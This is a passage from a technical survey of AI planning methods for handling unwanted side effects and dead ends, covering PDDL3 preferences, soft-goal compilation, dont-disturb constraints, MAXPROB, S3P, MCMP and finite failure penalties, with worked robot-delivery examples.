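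If the user labels a constraint as a preference, a plan may violate it. The user then writes a plan metric, a formula that scores plans, to set how much each violation adds to a plan's score. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006) gives an example with three preferences weighted 10, 5 and 1, in which lower scores are better. A plan that violates the preferences weighted 10 and 1 scores 11, while a plan that violates those weighted 5 and 1 scores 6.

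In the laboratory problem, suppose that loading and unloading cost 1 each, the drive through the laboratory costs 2 and the drive by corridor costs 8. Let *v* be the penalty for violating the preference that the glass always stays intact. Then

$$\text{laboratory: } 1+2+1+v=4+v \qquad\qquad \text{corridor: } 1+8+1=10$$

The planner's choice changes at *v* = 6, which is how much higher the corridor plan scores than the laboratory plan before the penalty is added. With a penalty of 5, the laboratory plan scores 9 and the planner breaks the glass, but raising the penalty to 7 brings the score to 11 and the planner takes the corridor. If the corridor plan's score rose by 20, the planner would break the glass even with a penalty of 7.

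PDDL3 counts violations but does not measure their size. If a single preference covers all the glasses in the laboratory, breaking one carries the same penalty as breaking fifty, and once a plan has broken one, breaking the rest adds no further penalty. The user can avoid this by writing a separate preference for each glass. Gerevini and Long make the same distinction with a group of tourists who should all visit Paris. A single preference for the whole group can be violated at most once, while separate preferences produce one violation for each tourist who misses the city.

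It can also be hard to choose a penalty high enough that the planner never trades the constraint away, because the user may not know how expensive the alternatives can get. For a constraint that should always matter more than the duration of the plan, Gerevini and Long propose minimising

$$\text{violations}+\left(1-\frac{1}{\text{total time}}\right)$$

For plans of at least one time unit, the term in brackets stays between 0 and 1. For a plan that takes 1,000 units, it is 0.999, which is still less than the penalty of 1 for a single violation. Duration therefore only decides between plans with the same number of violations.

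### Turning preferences into action costs

Planners for preferences once needed special algorithms, since they had to decide which preferences to satisfy as well as how. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that a planner that can minimise action costs is enough. Their method, which they first introduced in 2007, deals with soft goals, facts that the user would like to be true at the end and to which the user gives a value. It changes the problem as follows:

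1. Add an action called *end*, after which no ordinary action is available.
2. For each soft goal, add an action *collect*, which is free but requires the fact to be true, and an action *forgo*, which requires it to be false and costs as much as the soft goal is worth.
3. Add a new compulsory goal for each soft goal, which only its *collect* or *forgo* action can achieve.

Every plan for the new problem is an ordinary plan followed by *end* and a settling of accounts. If *U* is the total value of the soft goals that a plan achieves, minus the cost of its actions, then

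$$\text{cost of the extended plan}=-U+\text{total value of all soft goals}$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so the extended plan with the lowest cost also has the highest *U*. With *glass-intact* as a soft goal worth 7, the two plans for the laboratory problem compare as follows.

| Plan | Action cost | Settlement | New cost | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 4 | forgo, 7 | 11 | −4 |
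| Corridor | 10 | collect, 0 | 10 | −3 |

Each new cost equals 7 minus *U*. A user can also penalize an unwanted end state by giving its opposite a positive value, as the table does with broken and intact glass.

Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on competition problems. Among planners that guarantee an optimal plan, one ordinary cost-based planner solved 78 of the 180 compiled problems, while the winner of the 2008 competition for soft goals had solved 71 of the originals. Among planners without that guarantee, LAMA's plan was the best or tied for best in 97 of 110 problems by their table (their text gives 98), compared with 34 for the best specialised planner. In an earlier comparison by Benton, Do and Kambhampati, a specialised planner had done better than a cost-based one. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to an uninformative heuristic, which led the cost-based planner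 to give up every soft goal, and to the lack of a refinement that fixes the order of the settling actions.

The method checks only the final state. This is enough to detect broken glass that nobody mends, but not to detect that a robot crossed a nursery on its way to the office. In *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*, Ceriani and Gerevini (2015) therefore add a fact for each *always* preference that records a violation. No action can delete this fact, so the violation is still penalized at the end.

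One action may violate many preferences, depending on the state. For example, driving a truck could break any of 20 rules about traffic and cargo. A planner with a separate version of the action for every combination of broken and unbroken rules would need 2²⁰ versions. Ceriani and Gerevini instead split the action into a chain of 20 small steps, each of which checks one rule. Each step has two versions, one for each result, so there are 40 in all.

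In three domains with 60 problems, two ordinary planners, LAMA and Mercury, solved 59 and 58 of the compiled problems. Two planners built for preferences solved 56 and 21 of the original problems. One of the truck problems shows how many small values can add up to outweigh the goals. It had 12 soft goals and 59 *always* preferences, with each preference worth 1. LAMA's plan satisfied 71% of the preferences and none of the soft goals, while the plan from the specialised planner LPRPG-P satisfied 46% of the preferences and 58% of the soft goals. If each soft goal were also worth 1, LAMA's plan would still score higher, by 42 points to 34.

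### Constraints ranked above and below the goal

A planner can also settle conflicts between goals and constraints by ranking them in a fixed order instead of weighing them against each other, as Weld and Etzioni (1994) propose in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's examples, a program that must bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that it hasn't backed up.

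Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint. *Dont-disturb(C)* means that if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action. *Restore(C)* lets C become false during the plan, but if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, a program could uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards.

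Both constraints refer to the starting state, which makes them more lenient than an avoid condition. If a glass is already broken when the robot receives its order, no plan can satisfy an avoid condition that forbids broken glass, while *dont-disturb* only forbids breaking the other glasses.

To enforce *dont-disturb*, the planner compares each effect of an action with each constraint before it adds the action to the plan. This takes time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. If the two may conflict, the planner has four possible responses:

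- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing and the planner can add it.
- *Confront*: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action takes place.
- *Evade*: the planner adds steps that make the effect harmless.
- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way.

Suppose a constraint requires every file either to exist on disk or to have a copy on tape, and the program considers deleting *paper.tex*. The file existed at the start, so the program can't disavow the effect. Deletion is unconditional, so the program can't confront the effect either. It can evade the conflict by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must refuse to delete the file.

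The planner handles *restore* in a separate clean-up phase. It first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering *restore*, then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan has disturbed, and abandons any clean-up goals it can't achieve. This can go wrong if two actions would serve equally well and the planner picks the one whose effects can't be undone. Weld and Etzioni found no such case in the examples they studied, where most actions were easy to reverse. Reconsidering the original plan whenever the clean-up fails would solve the problem, but could mean searching through every way of reaching the goal.

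The planner won't violate a *dont-disturb* constraint to reach a goal, and it refuses the order if it has no safe way to carry it out. If a goal conflicts with a *restore* constraint, the planner achieves the goal and leaves the mess. The user doesn't have to assign values to outcomes. But a *dont-disturb* constraint on a cheap glass would stop the robot from delivering urgent medicine if the glass stood in the only path. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints because finding the best plan under a utility function may require comparing all plans. They left open whether a planner could handle trade-offs without what they call "expensive decision theoretic techniques".

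### When no permitted plan reaches the goal

If the corridor is closed and the user has forbidden broken glass, the robot can't deliver the parcel. It can report failure, as planners with hard avoid conditions do, but the user then needs to know whether the planner proved that no permitted plan exists or ran out of time. In the experiment by Steinmetz and colleagues, pruning alone proved only 83 of the 290 impossible problems unsolvable within 30 minutes, which would have left a user without an answer on the other 207. Better detection of hopeless states is therefore useful even when no plan exists.

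The planner could also relax the constraint into a preference with a penalty. A penalty can only affect the choice between plans that the planner may return, so it does not protect the glass if delivery remains compulsory. The laboratory plan is then the only plan, and the planner chooses it even if the penalty is a million.

For the penalty to have any effect here, the user must allow the planner to drop the goal. Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, describes the general case as oversubscription planning, in which the user has many goals of different value and may not have enough resources to achieve them all. If delivery is worth 100 in the laboratory problem, the laboratory plan has a net value of 100 − 4 − *v* and doing nothing has a net value of 0, so the robot stays put if the penalty *v* exceeds 96. If there were three parcels and only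 one had to go through the laboratory, the robot could deliver just the other two.

The three responses suit different users. A hospital might prefer a report of failure that a person can act on at once, while a warehouse with thousands of parcels may want the robot to skip one and carry on. The planner can't derive the preferred response from the avoid condition, so the user has to specify it.

### Possible outcomes without probabilities

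All these methods assume that the model specifies whether a plan will break the glass. Suppose the glass breaks in one of every million drives through the laboratory. A classical planner can represent the drive only as an action that always breaks the glass or one that never does. If the model leaves the breakage out, no penalty or avoid condition applies to it, although a fleet that made 100,000 such drives would have about a 9.5% chance of breaking something. If the model treats the breakage as certain, an avoid condition rules out driving through the laboratory, however long the detour.

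Determinisation leads to the same dilemma in the four-route example. With only the most likely outcomes, no route causes damage and the planner chooses Direct, the cheapest. If the planner instead counts damage as certain wherever it is possible, and ignores the risk of an empty battery, the scores are

| Route | Cost with penalty *v* for damage |
|---|---|
| Direct | 2 + *v* |
| Corridor | 5 + *v* |
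| Yard | 10 + *v* |
| Outside | 12 |

The planner chooses Direct if *v* is below 10 and Outside if it is above 10. It never chooses Corridor or Yard, whatever the penalty, because they seem to cause the same damage as Direct at a higher cost. Yet many users would think Corridor worth its 3 extra units of cost, because it is far less likely than Direct to break anything.

One use for avoid conditions, according to Steinmetz and colleagues, is to mark risky states in a deterministic approximation of a probabilistic problem. Someone must then decide, before the planner compares any routes, how much risk makes a state forbidden.

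Planning for nondeterministic actions, whose possible outcomes the model lists without probabilities, avoids the choice between impossible and certain. The planner looks for a policy, and researchers distinguish three grades of solution:

- A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
- A strong plan reaches it in every possible run, within a limited number of steps.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat actions indefinitely, but from every state it can lead to, it still has some way to the goal.

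The climber on the roof has a weak plan, climbing down without the ladder, and a strong one, calling for help. In the tyre problem, a route with a spare at every stop gives a strong plan, since the car needs at most one repair after each move. Pushing a stuck door until it opens is a strong cyclic plan but not a strong one, because nothing limits the number of pushes. It succeeds only if the door is fair, meaning that an outcome that remains possible must eventually occur.

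To find a strong plan, the planner works backwards from the set of goal states. It adds every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the set then includes the starting state, a strong plan exists. To find a strong cyclic plan, the planner starts with all states, then removes actions that may lead outside the set and states that no longer have a path to the goal, repeating both steps until nothing changes. To handle an avoid condition in either procedure, the planner only has to remove the forbidden states at the beginning.

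These grades reflect goal probability only coarsely. In a problem with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, a policy is strong cyclic exactly when its goal probability is 1, and weak when its goal probability is above 0. The planner can therefore identify a policy that is certain to succeed without being given any probabilities, but it can't distinguish between policies whose goal probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the four-route example, the battery may run out on any route, so all four policies are only weak. The planner therefore doesn't distinguish Direct, which arrives in 98% of runs, from Outside, which arrives in 90%.

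Rare outcomes can also make the labels "strong cyclic" and "weak" misleading, by overrating some plans and underrating others. If a door opens on one push in a million, pushing it until it opens is a strong cyclic plan, even though it takes a million pushes on average. A short walk with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall is only a weak plan. A planner that accepts only strong cyclic plans would therefore choose the door over the walk.

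## Putting the probability of success first

A planner given the probabilities of outcomes can distinguish a one-in-a-million fall from a likely one. The simplest way to use these probabilities is MAXPROB, which maximises the probability of reaching the goal and ignores costs. Some planners also consider cost, but only to break ties between plans that are equally likely to succeed.

### An equation for the goal probability

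The highest achievable goal probability, P*(s), is 1 in a goal state and 0 in any other state where no action is available. Everywhere else,

$$P^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')$$

The goal probability of an action is the average of the goal probabilities of the states it may lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. The goal probability of a state is the highest goal probability among its actions. Unlike the Bellman equation for expected cost, the equation for goal probability has no cost term.

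For example, a robot has to open a locked door. Each attempt opens the door with probability 0.5, leaves it locked with probability 0.3, and leads to a dead end with probability 0.2 because the key breaks. If *x* is the probability of reaching the goal from the locked door, then *x* = 0.5 + 0.3*x*, so *x* = 5/7, or about 0.714.

Value iteration finds this number by starting with an estimate of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applying the equation to every state. The estimates for the locked door are 0.5, 0.65, 0.695, 0.709 and so on. After *n* rounds, the estimate is the highest probability of reaching the goal within *n* steps, so it can only rise towards the true value. Dead ends cause no difficulty because their estimates stay at 0.

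If every action uses part of a limited budget, the planner needs only one round of updates. The robot has less budget left after each action, so it can never return to an earlier state. The planner can therefore work backwards from the final states, updating each state once.

### Loops that cost nothing

Value iteration needs a value for every state the robot could reach, and there may be too many to store. Heuristic search aims to store fewer by exploring only the states that the robot could reach under the policy that currently looks best, revising their estimates as it goes. The initial estimates must not be too low, because the planner might then pass over a good route and never correct the estimate. For MAXPROB, the obvious choice is an estimate of 1 for every state that the planner hasn't recognised as a dead end.

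This choice fails if the robot can also wait at the door. With an estimate of 1 for the locked door, trying the lock has a value of 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, while waiting has a value of 1 because it leads back to the same state. The planner therefore keeps the estimate of 1 and sees no reason to change it. The equation is now

$$x=\max(0.5+0.3x,\; x)$$

which holds for every *x* from 5/7 up to 1. Only the smallest solution is the goal probability. Value iteration reaches it from below, but a search that starts at 1 is stuck there.

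In an ordinary SSP, each wait adds to the expected cost, so before long waiting looks worse than trying the lock. MAXPROB ignores costs, so a loop like this one carries no penalty, even if each wait takes an hour.

In 2011, Kolobov, Mausam, Weld and Geffner dealt with such loops using FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"). The planner runs a complete heuristic search, then looks for traps, which are groups of states that the robot would never leave if it kept choosing actions that look best. It merges each trap into a single state, keeps only the actions that lead out, and searches again. In the door example, this removes the waiting action, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.74 and 0.722, approaching 0.714.

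The original FRET considers every action that ties for best. This takes a lot of work at the start, when nearly every state has an estimate of 1 and nearly every action ties. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, proposed a variant that considers only the action the planner has currently selected in each state. It may need more rounds, but each round covers far fewer states.

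### Which algorithms work best

Before that paper, researchers had tested heuristic search for exact MAXPROB on only one domain, the exploding blocks problems. They had also let the search, but not value iteration, discard dead ends early, so nobody could tell whether the search or the early discarding had produced the improvement. Steinmetz and colleagues tested the two separately on 1,089 problems. The problems came from planning competitions, from transport and exploration tasks with limited resources, and from simulated attacks on computer networks, which security testers use to find weaknesses. No state could recur in 925 of the problems, while the other 164 could contain loops.

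The planners used all-outcomes determinisation to discard dead ends. A state is a dead end if it has no plan even when the planner can choose the outcome of each action. With a limited budget, the planner can also discard a state if a lower bound on the cost of such a plan exceeds the remaining budget.

The table gives the number of problems solved within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. LRTDP and HDP are heuristic searches. LRTDP simulates runs and updates the states along them, while HDP goes through the current policy's states systematically.

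| Method | No loops (925), dead ends kept | No loops, dead ends discarded | Loops (164), dead ends kept | Loops, dead ends discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 546 | 658 | 81 | 83 |
| LRTDP with original FRET | FRET not needed | FRET not needed | 81 | 84 |
| LRTDP (new FRET for loops) | 581 | 718 | 96 | 105 |
| HDP (new FRET for loops) | 577 | 718 | 98 | 108 |

On the problems without loops, discarding dead ends let value iteration solve 112 more, and replacing value iteration with heuristic search added another 60. On the problems with loops, discarding dead ends made little difference to value iteration, and heuristic search with the original FRET did hardly any better. The improvement there came mainly from the new variant of FRET. In the exploding blocks domain, HDP with the new variant solved all 15 problems, while value iteration solved 6.

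Heuristic search solves more problems mainly because it stores fewer states. On problems without loops, LRTDP often visited about a tenth as many states as value iteration, and in rare cases a thousandth. It wasn't always faster, though, because it updates the same states many times. When value iteration had enough memory to finish, it often finished first. The new FRET also did badly in one transport domain, where it needed over 20,000 rounds on average while the original needed 11.

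Even the best methods failed to solve 207 of the problems without loops and 56 of those with loops. A planner that must guarantee the highest goal probability is therefore limited to fairly small problems.

### Breaking ties by cost

MAXPROB does not specify which policy to choose when several have the highest probability of reaching the goal. If two routes reach the goal with probability 0.95 and one takes ten times as long, either is a correct answer. Two papers from 2012 independently proposed choosing, among these policies, the one with the lowest conditional cost, the expected cost over only the runs that reach the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch called such problems stochastic safest and shortest path problems, or S3P. Kolobov and colleagues called their model iSSPUDE, for an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for entering one. If all actions have positive costs, the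 two objectives are the same.

The algorithm has two stages. The first computes P* by one of the methods above. The second builds a smaller problem and minimises the expected cost there:

1. Remove all dead ends.
2. In each remaining state, keep only the actions that achieve P*(s).
3. Replace each transition probability by

$$T'(s,a,s')=\frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

4. Find the policy with the lowest expected cost, using these new probabilities.

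The formula in step 3 gives the probability that the action led to *s*′, given that the run reaches the goal. States from which the robot usually fails therefore get less weight, and dead ends would get none. The smaller problem is an ordinary SSP, so standard methods can solve it.

In the earlier example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, where the goal probability is 0.95, the reweighting lowers the first action's chance of leading to the intermediate state from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.053. Under the reweighted probabilities, the robot always reaches the goal from that state. The conditional cost is therefore 1 + 0.053 × 1 = 1.053, slightly less than the 1.1 for all runs.

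His example has three more actions at the start, and each shows something different about the two stages:

- One has the same outcomes as the first action but costs 2. It survives the first stage, and the second stage rejects it because its conditional cost is 2.05. (The paper prints 1.85, but its own sum, 1.95/0.95, gives 2.05.)
- Another has a cost of −1, so the robot gains by taking it, but it leads to the dead end with probability 0.9. Its expected cost over all runs is −0.9, so a planner that minimised only expected cost would choose it, with a goal probability of 0.05. The first stage removes it.
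- The last is to stay put. It survives the first stage, because a robot that waits once still has a 0.95 chance afterwards. A robot that always waits never arrives.

The second stage rules out endless waiting if each wait has a positive cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch proved that an optimal policy exists for any costs, including negative ones, but his algorithm is guaranteed to find it only if every action outside the goal has a positive cost.

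The order of the stages also matters, because minimizing conditional cost alone would favor policies that give up. A robot could abandon every delivery that met a delay, and its few successful runs would all be low-cost. The second stage can't lower the cost this way because the first has already fixed the goal probability.

The guarantee takes computing time. On 21 competition problems, Kolobov and colleagues found that this method took at least ten times as long as a model with a finite penalty for failure, which produced equally good policies. The gap was widest when the robot could avoid all dead ends. The initial estimate of 1 is then correct for the start and every state on a safe route, but the original FRET may have to go through a huge number of tied actions to confirm it.

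### Whether failed runs should count

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, studied another way to break ties, MCMP ("min-cost given max-prob"). It also considers only policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, but it counts the cost of all runs, including those that fail. They reported solving problems up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

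The two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose that a robot can cross a river by a tunnel or a bridge and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 either way. If it fails, it does so almost at once on the bridge but only after trying for a long time in the tunnel. Costs stop accumulating once the robot is stuck, since the average over all runs would otherwise be infinite.

| Policy | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run | Conditional cost (S3P) | Cost over all runs (MCMP) |
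|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 |
| Bridge | 12 | 2 | 12 | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 |

S3P chooses the tunnel and would still do so if a failed run there cost 5,000. MCMP chooses the bridge and would switch to the tunnel only if a failed run there cost less than 20.

Teichteil-Königsbuch built a similar conflict into a grid world in which a robot looks for treasure. Each door the robot passes has a 0.25 probability of making the treasure vanish. Two routes give the same probability of reaching the goal. One is shorter, but each move on it costs more after a failure. Planners that minimised cost over all runs, with later costs discounted to keep the total finite, took the longer route. His own planner took the shorter one, which he considered an advantage because his objective excluded the costs of failed runs.

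The costs of failed runs matter to the user if they are fuel or repair bills, because the user pays those even when a delivery fails. MCMP then gives the correct total. S3P fits better if the user only wants to know how long a successful delivery takes. In the four-route example, failed runs cost as much as successful ones, so the two objectives always agree.

### Lives against minutes

Giving the probability of success strict priority means the user doesn't have to decide how much time or other resources a higher chance of success is worth. Kolobov and colleagues argue for this approach with the example of climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means death. The climbers may place infinite value on their own lives, so it makes no sense to ask how many hours saved would compensate for a higher risk of dying. The planner should find the safest route and consider time only when choosing between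 equally safe ones.

The argument works well when every run ends either at the goal or in a dead end and all dead ends are equally bad. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the goal probability, so MAXPROB also minimizes the probability of disaster. The user doesn't need to describe the dangers separately or quantify them.

However, a climber can usually turn back. Suppose a storm comes up on the last day of the season. If the climbers go on, they have a 10% chance of reaching the summit and a 90% chance of dying. If they turn back, they survive but can't try again. Being safe at base camp is then a dead end by definition, because the summit is out of reach. The goal probability is 0 for turning back and 0.1 for going on, so MAXPROB sends the climbers on. In this model, death is infinitely worse than any loss of time or money, but no worse than missing the summit. Changing the goal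 to "reach the summit or return alive" would save the climbers, but then sending them up at all would not improve the chance of success.

### One chance in a million

Strict priority also gives odd results when goal probabilities differ only slightly. Suppose one route has a goal probability of 0.900001 and a cost of 1,000,000, while another has a goal probability of 0.9 and a cost of 10. MAXPROB chooses the first, and so do S3P, iSSPUDE and MCMP, because cost matters only in a tie. Over a million deliveries, this choice would add almost a trillion to the total cost and deliver, on average, one more parcel. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, object that none of these criteria really offers a compromise between probability and cost. They prefer GUBS, a criterion based on expected utility, under which a large enough reduction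 in cost can outweigh a lower goal probability.

A defender of strict priority could reply that this is what it means to treat a life as priceless. If the failed run kills someone, many people would hesitate to call the extra expense absurd. But the reply doesn't help when only parcels are at stake. Strict priority also still implies an exchange rate between failure and expense. Kolobov and colleagues prove that in any given problem a large enough finite penalty for failure leads to the same policies, so the user accepts a very large penalty without being told its size.

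Another reply is that nobody knows the probabilities to six decimal places, so the planner should treat such small differences as ties. Planners already do this to some extent. On problems with loops, Steinmetz and colleagues stopped updating when no estimate changed by more than 0.00005, which is 50 times the difference between the two routes. But if any two policies within 0.01 of each other count as tied, then 0.90 ties with 0.892 and 0.892 ties with 0.884, even though 0.90 beats 0.884. A series of swaps to lower-cost policies could therefore reduce the goal probability a long way. Measuring the tolerance from the best achievable probability avoids this, but it turns the objective into a minimum success threshold, which the user has to choose.

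### Damage that never stops the robot

Because MAXPROB ignores passable side-effect states, it chooses Direct in the four-route example. It would still choose Direct if that route broke glass in every run, or if the robot injured someone each time and drove on. The cost stage can't correct this because it only breaks ties, and no other route ties with Direct. If only Yard and Outside were open, they would tie at 0.90, and the planner would take Yard because it costs 10 instead of 12. It would do so even though Yard causes damage in 2% of runs and Outside never does.

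The user can instead put damage first, so that the planner minimises the probability of damage, then maximises the goal probability, and considers cost last. It then chooses Outside, which has a goal probability 8 percentage points lower than Direct and six times the cost. Neither order selects Corridor, although it is far less destructive than Direct and its goal probability is only 3 percentage points lower. Direct has a higher goal probability than Corridor and Outside has a lower probability of damage, and strict priority does not allow a trade-off between the two measures.

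Tiny differences are a problem here too. Suppose the robot can also stay in the storeroom, where it can't break anything. Neither Outside nor staying put risks damage, so the robot chooses Outside because it has a chance of delivering the parcel. If Outside had even a one-in-a-million chance of damage, the robot would never leave the storeroom.

A user could also keep MAXPROB and redefine the goal as delivery without damage, which makes broken glass a dead end. If damage and arrival are again independent, the probability of a clean delivery is 0.686 for Direct, 0.9025 for Corridor, 0.882 for Yard and 0.90 for Outside. The planner therefore chooses Corridor, which may well be the route a user would pick. But the new goal treats a delivery that breaks glass as no better than a parcel that never arrives. After the first breakage, the goal probability is 0 whatever the robot does, so MAXPROB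 no longer favors plans that finish the delivery or spare the rest of the glass.

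## Putting a price on failure and on bad states

A user who thinks it excessive to give success strict priority can assign failure a penalty, in the same units as the action costs, and have the planner minimise the total. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveller would miss the concert if they missed the connection.

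Suppose the ticket cost 500 and missing the concert counts as losing that amount. The jet costs 10,000 and arrives in time with probability 0.99, so its expected cost is 10,000 + 0.01 × 500 = 10,005. The regular flight costs 200 and arrives in time with probability 0.7, so its expected cost is 200 + 0.3 × 500 = 350. Staying at home costs 500. The traveller should therefore take the regular flight, although a planner using MAXPROB would choose the jet.

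### The give-up action

Kolobov and colleagues call this model fSSPUDE, an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty D. The obvious way to apply the penalty, adding D when the robot enters a dead end and stopping the run there, has two problems. The planner doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends, and a state from which the robot can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than the dead end's 100. Raising D to 200 would fix this state, but for any D, the action in another state could cost enough to cause the same problem.

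Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the robot give up anywhere, not just in dead ends. If the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the robot pays D and the run ends. The Bellman equation becomes

$$J(s)=\min\left\{D,\;\min_{a}\left[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\right]\right\}$$

To implement this, the planner gives every state a give-up action that costs D and leads to the goal with certainty. The model then treats the run as finished, even though the robot hasn't delivered anything. Every state now has a sure way to the goal, so the problem is an ordinary SSP and the standard algorithms can solve it. In a dead end where each step costs 1, value iteration now raises the estimate only until it reaches D, instead of adding 1 forever.

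The cap also means that the planner never expects to spend more than D from any state. If D is 50 and a delivery is certain to succeed at a cost of 60, the robot gives up, even though nothing prevents it from arriving. A price for failure is therefore also a price for the goal. The four-route example has had such a price from the beginning, because arrival is worth 100:

$$100\times P-\text{cost}=100-\left[\text{cost}+100\times(1-P)\right]$$

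P is the probability of reaching the goal. The term in square brackets is the expected cost with a penalty of 100 for failure. This expected cost is 4 for Direct, 10 for Corridor, 20 for Yard and 22 for Outside. The route with the lowest expected cost also has the highest net value.

### How large the penalty has to be

Kolobov and colleagues give an example with two actions. One costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. The other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second. The planner may then return either action, even though the first fails half the time, because it considers the goal probability only through its effect on expected cost.

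With any D above 4, the planner chooses the sure action. More generally, it prefers the safer of two policies if

$$D>\frac{\text{extra cost of the safer policy}}{\text{reduction in the probability of failure}}$$

In the earlier example with goal probabilities of 0.900001 and 0.9, the planner would choose the safer route only if D were above about a trillion. If a user sets D at 10,000, the planner will choose the route with the 0.9 probability.

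Kolobov and colleagues used D = 500 in the experiments described earlier, where a finite penalty produced equally good policies at least ten times faster than an infinite one. They had looked at each problem and tried to find a penalty that was easy to justify.

They then checked whether the speed depended on D being small. In the worst case, the planner's estimate for a dead end starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each update, so it needs 500 updates to reach a D of 500 and 500 million to reach a D of 500 million. Yet raising D to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the planner's heuristics detected most dead ends and set their estimates to D at once. Without those heuristics, the running time rose by orders of magnitude.

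These results support using the finite penalty as a practical shortcut, at least in the two domains they cover. The shortcut has no guarantee, though. The planner doesn't report whether D was above the threshold, and checking would mean solving the slower problem as well.

### A price for broken glass

A penalty for a passable side-effect state works differently, because the run must continue after the robot has paid it. In the four-route example, let D now be the penalty for breaking glass, charged at most once per run. The score of a route is its net value minus D times its damage probability:

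| Route | Score | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 96 − 0.30D | 93 | 66 | 36 | −24 |
| Corridor | 90 − 0.05D | 89.5 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Yard | 80 − 0.02D | 79.8 | 78 | 76 | 72 |
| Outside | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Direct and Corridor score equally when 96 − 0.30D = 90 − 0.05D, which gives D = 24. Corridor and Outside score equally when 90 − 0.05D = 78, which gives D = 240. The planner therefore chooses Direct if D is below 24, Corridor if it is between 24 and 240, and Outside if it is above 240.

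The two strict orders in the previous section did not select Corridor, and neither did the classical planner that treated possible damage as certain. A planner given a price and the probabilities selects it over a wide range of prices. This method also doesn't require information about whether damage and failed deliveries tend to happen in the same runs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Redefining the goal as delivery without damage did require that information.

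### Why no price selects Yard

Yard beats Outside if 80 − 0.02D is above 78, which requires D to be below 100. It beats Corridor if 80 − 0.02D is above 90 − 0.05D, which requires D to be above 333. No value of D satisfies both conditions, so the planner never chooses Yard.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph that plots each route as a point, with damage probability on the horizontal axis and net value on the vertical axis. For a given D, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope D, and a higher line means a higher score. The best route is therefore the last point the line touches as it moves upwards with its slope fixed. Changing D changes the slope, so a different route can become the best.

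A straight line from Outside, at (0, 78), to Corridor, at (0.05, 90), has a height of 78 + 12 × 0.02/0.05 = 82.8 at a damage probability of 0.02. Yard has that damage probability but a net value of only 80, so it lies 2.8 below the line. A sliding line of any slope that passes through Yard therefore has at least one of the other two points above it. A weighted sum can select only points on the upper edge of the shape formed by stretching a string around all the points, and Yard is inside that shape.

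This would not bother a user who makes many deliveries and is willing to mix routes at random. Taking Corridor 40% of the time and Outside 60% gives a damage probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same as Yard, and an average net value of 82.8. But some users can't or won't mix. A hospital might want a single approved route with at most a 2% chance of damage. Yard would be better than Outside for that hospital, at 80 instead of 78, but no penalty will make the planner propose it.

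A small change in cost can let the planner choose such a route. If Yard cost 7 instead of 10, its net value would be 83, just above the line, and the planner would choose it if D were between 233 and 250. The user would still have to set D within that narrow range to find a route that may suit them well.

### When failing early is cheap

A penalty for failure can also favour a policy that is worse in every respect the user cares about. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example with two policies. The safe one always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky one starts with an action that costs 5. With probability 0.4 it leads to a path to the goal, for a total cost of 25, and otherwise it leads straight to a dead end. The expected cost of the risky policy is

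$$0.4\times 25+0.6\times(5+D)=13+0.6D$$

With D = 10, this is 19, so the planner chooses the risky policy over the safe one, even though the risky policy fails in 60% of runs and costs more when it succeeds. This happens because a failed run costs only 15, including the penalty, which is less than a successful run of either policy. The two policies have equal expected cost when 13 + 0.6D = 20, so the planner chooses the safe one only if D is above 7/0.6, or about 11.7.

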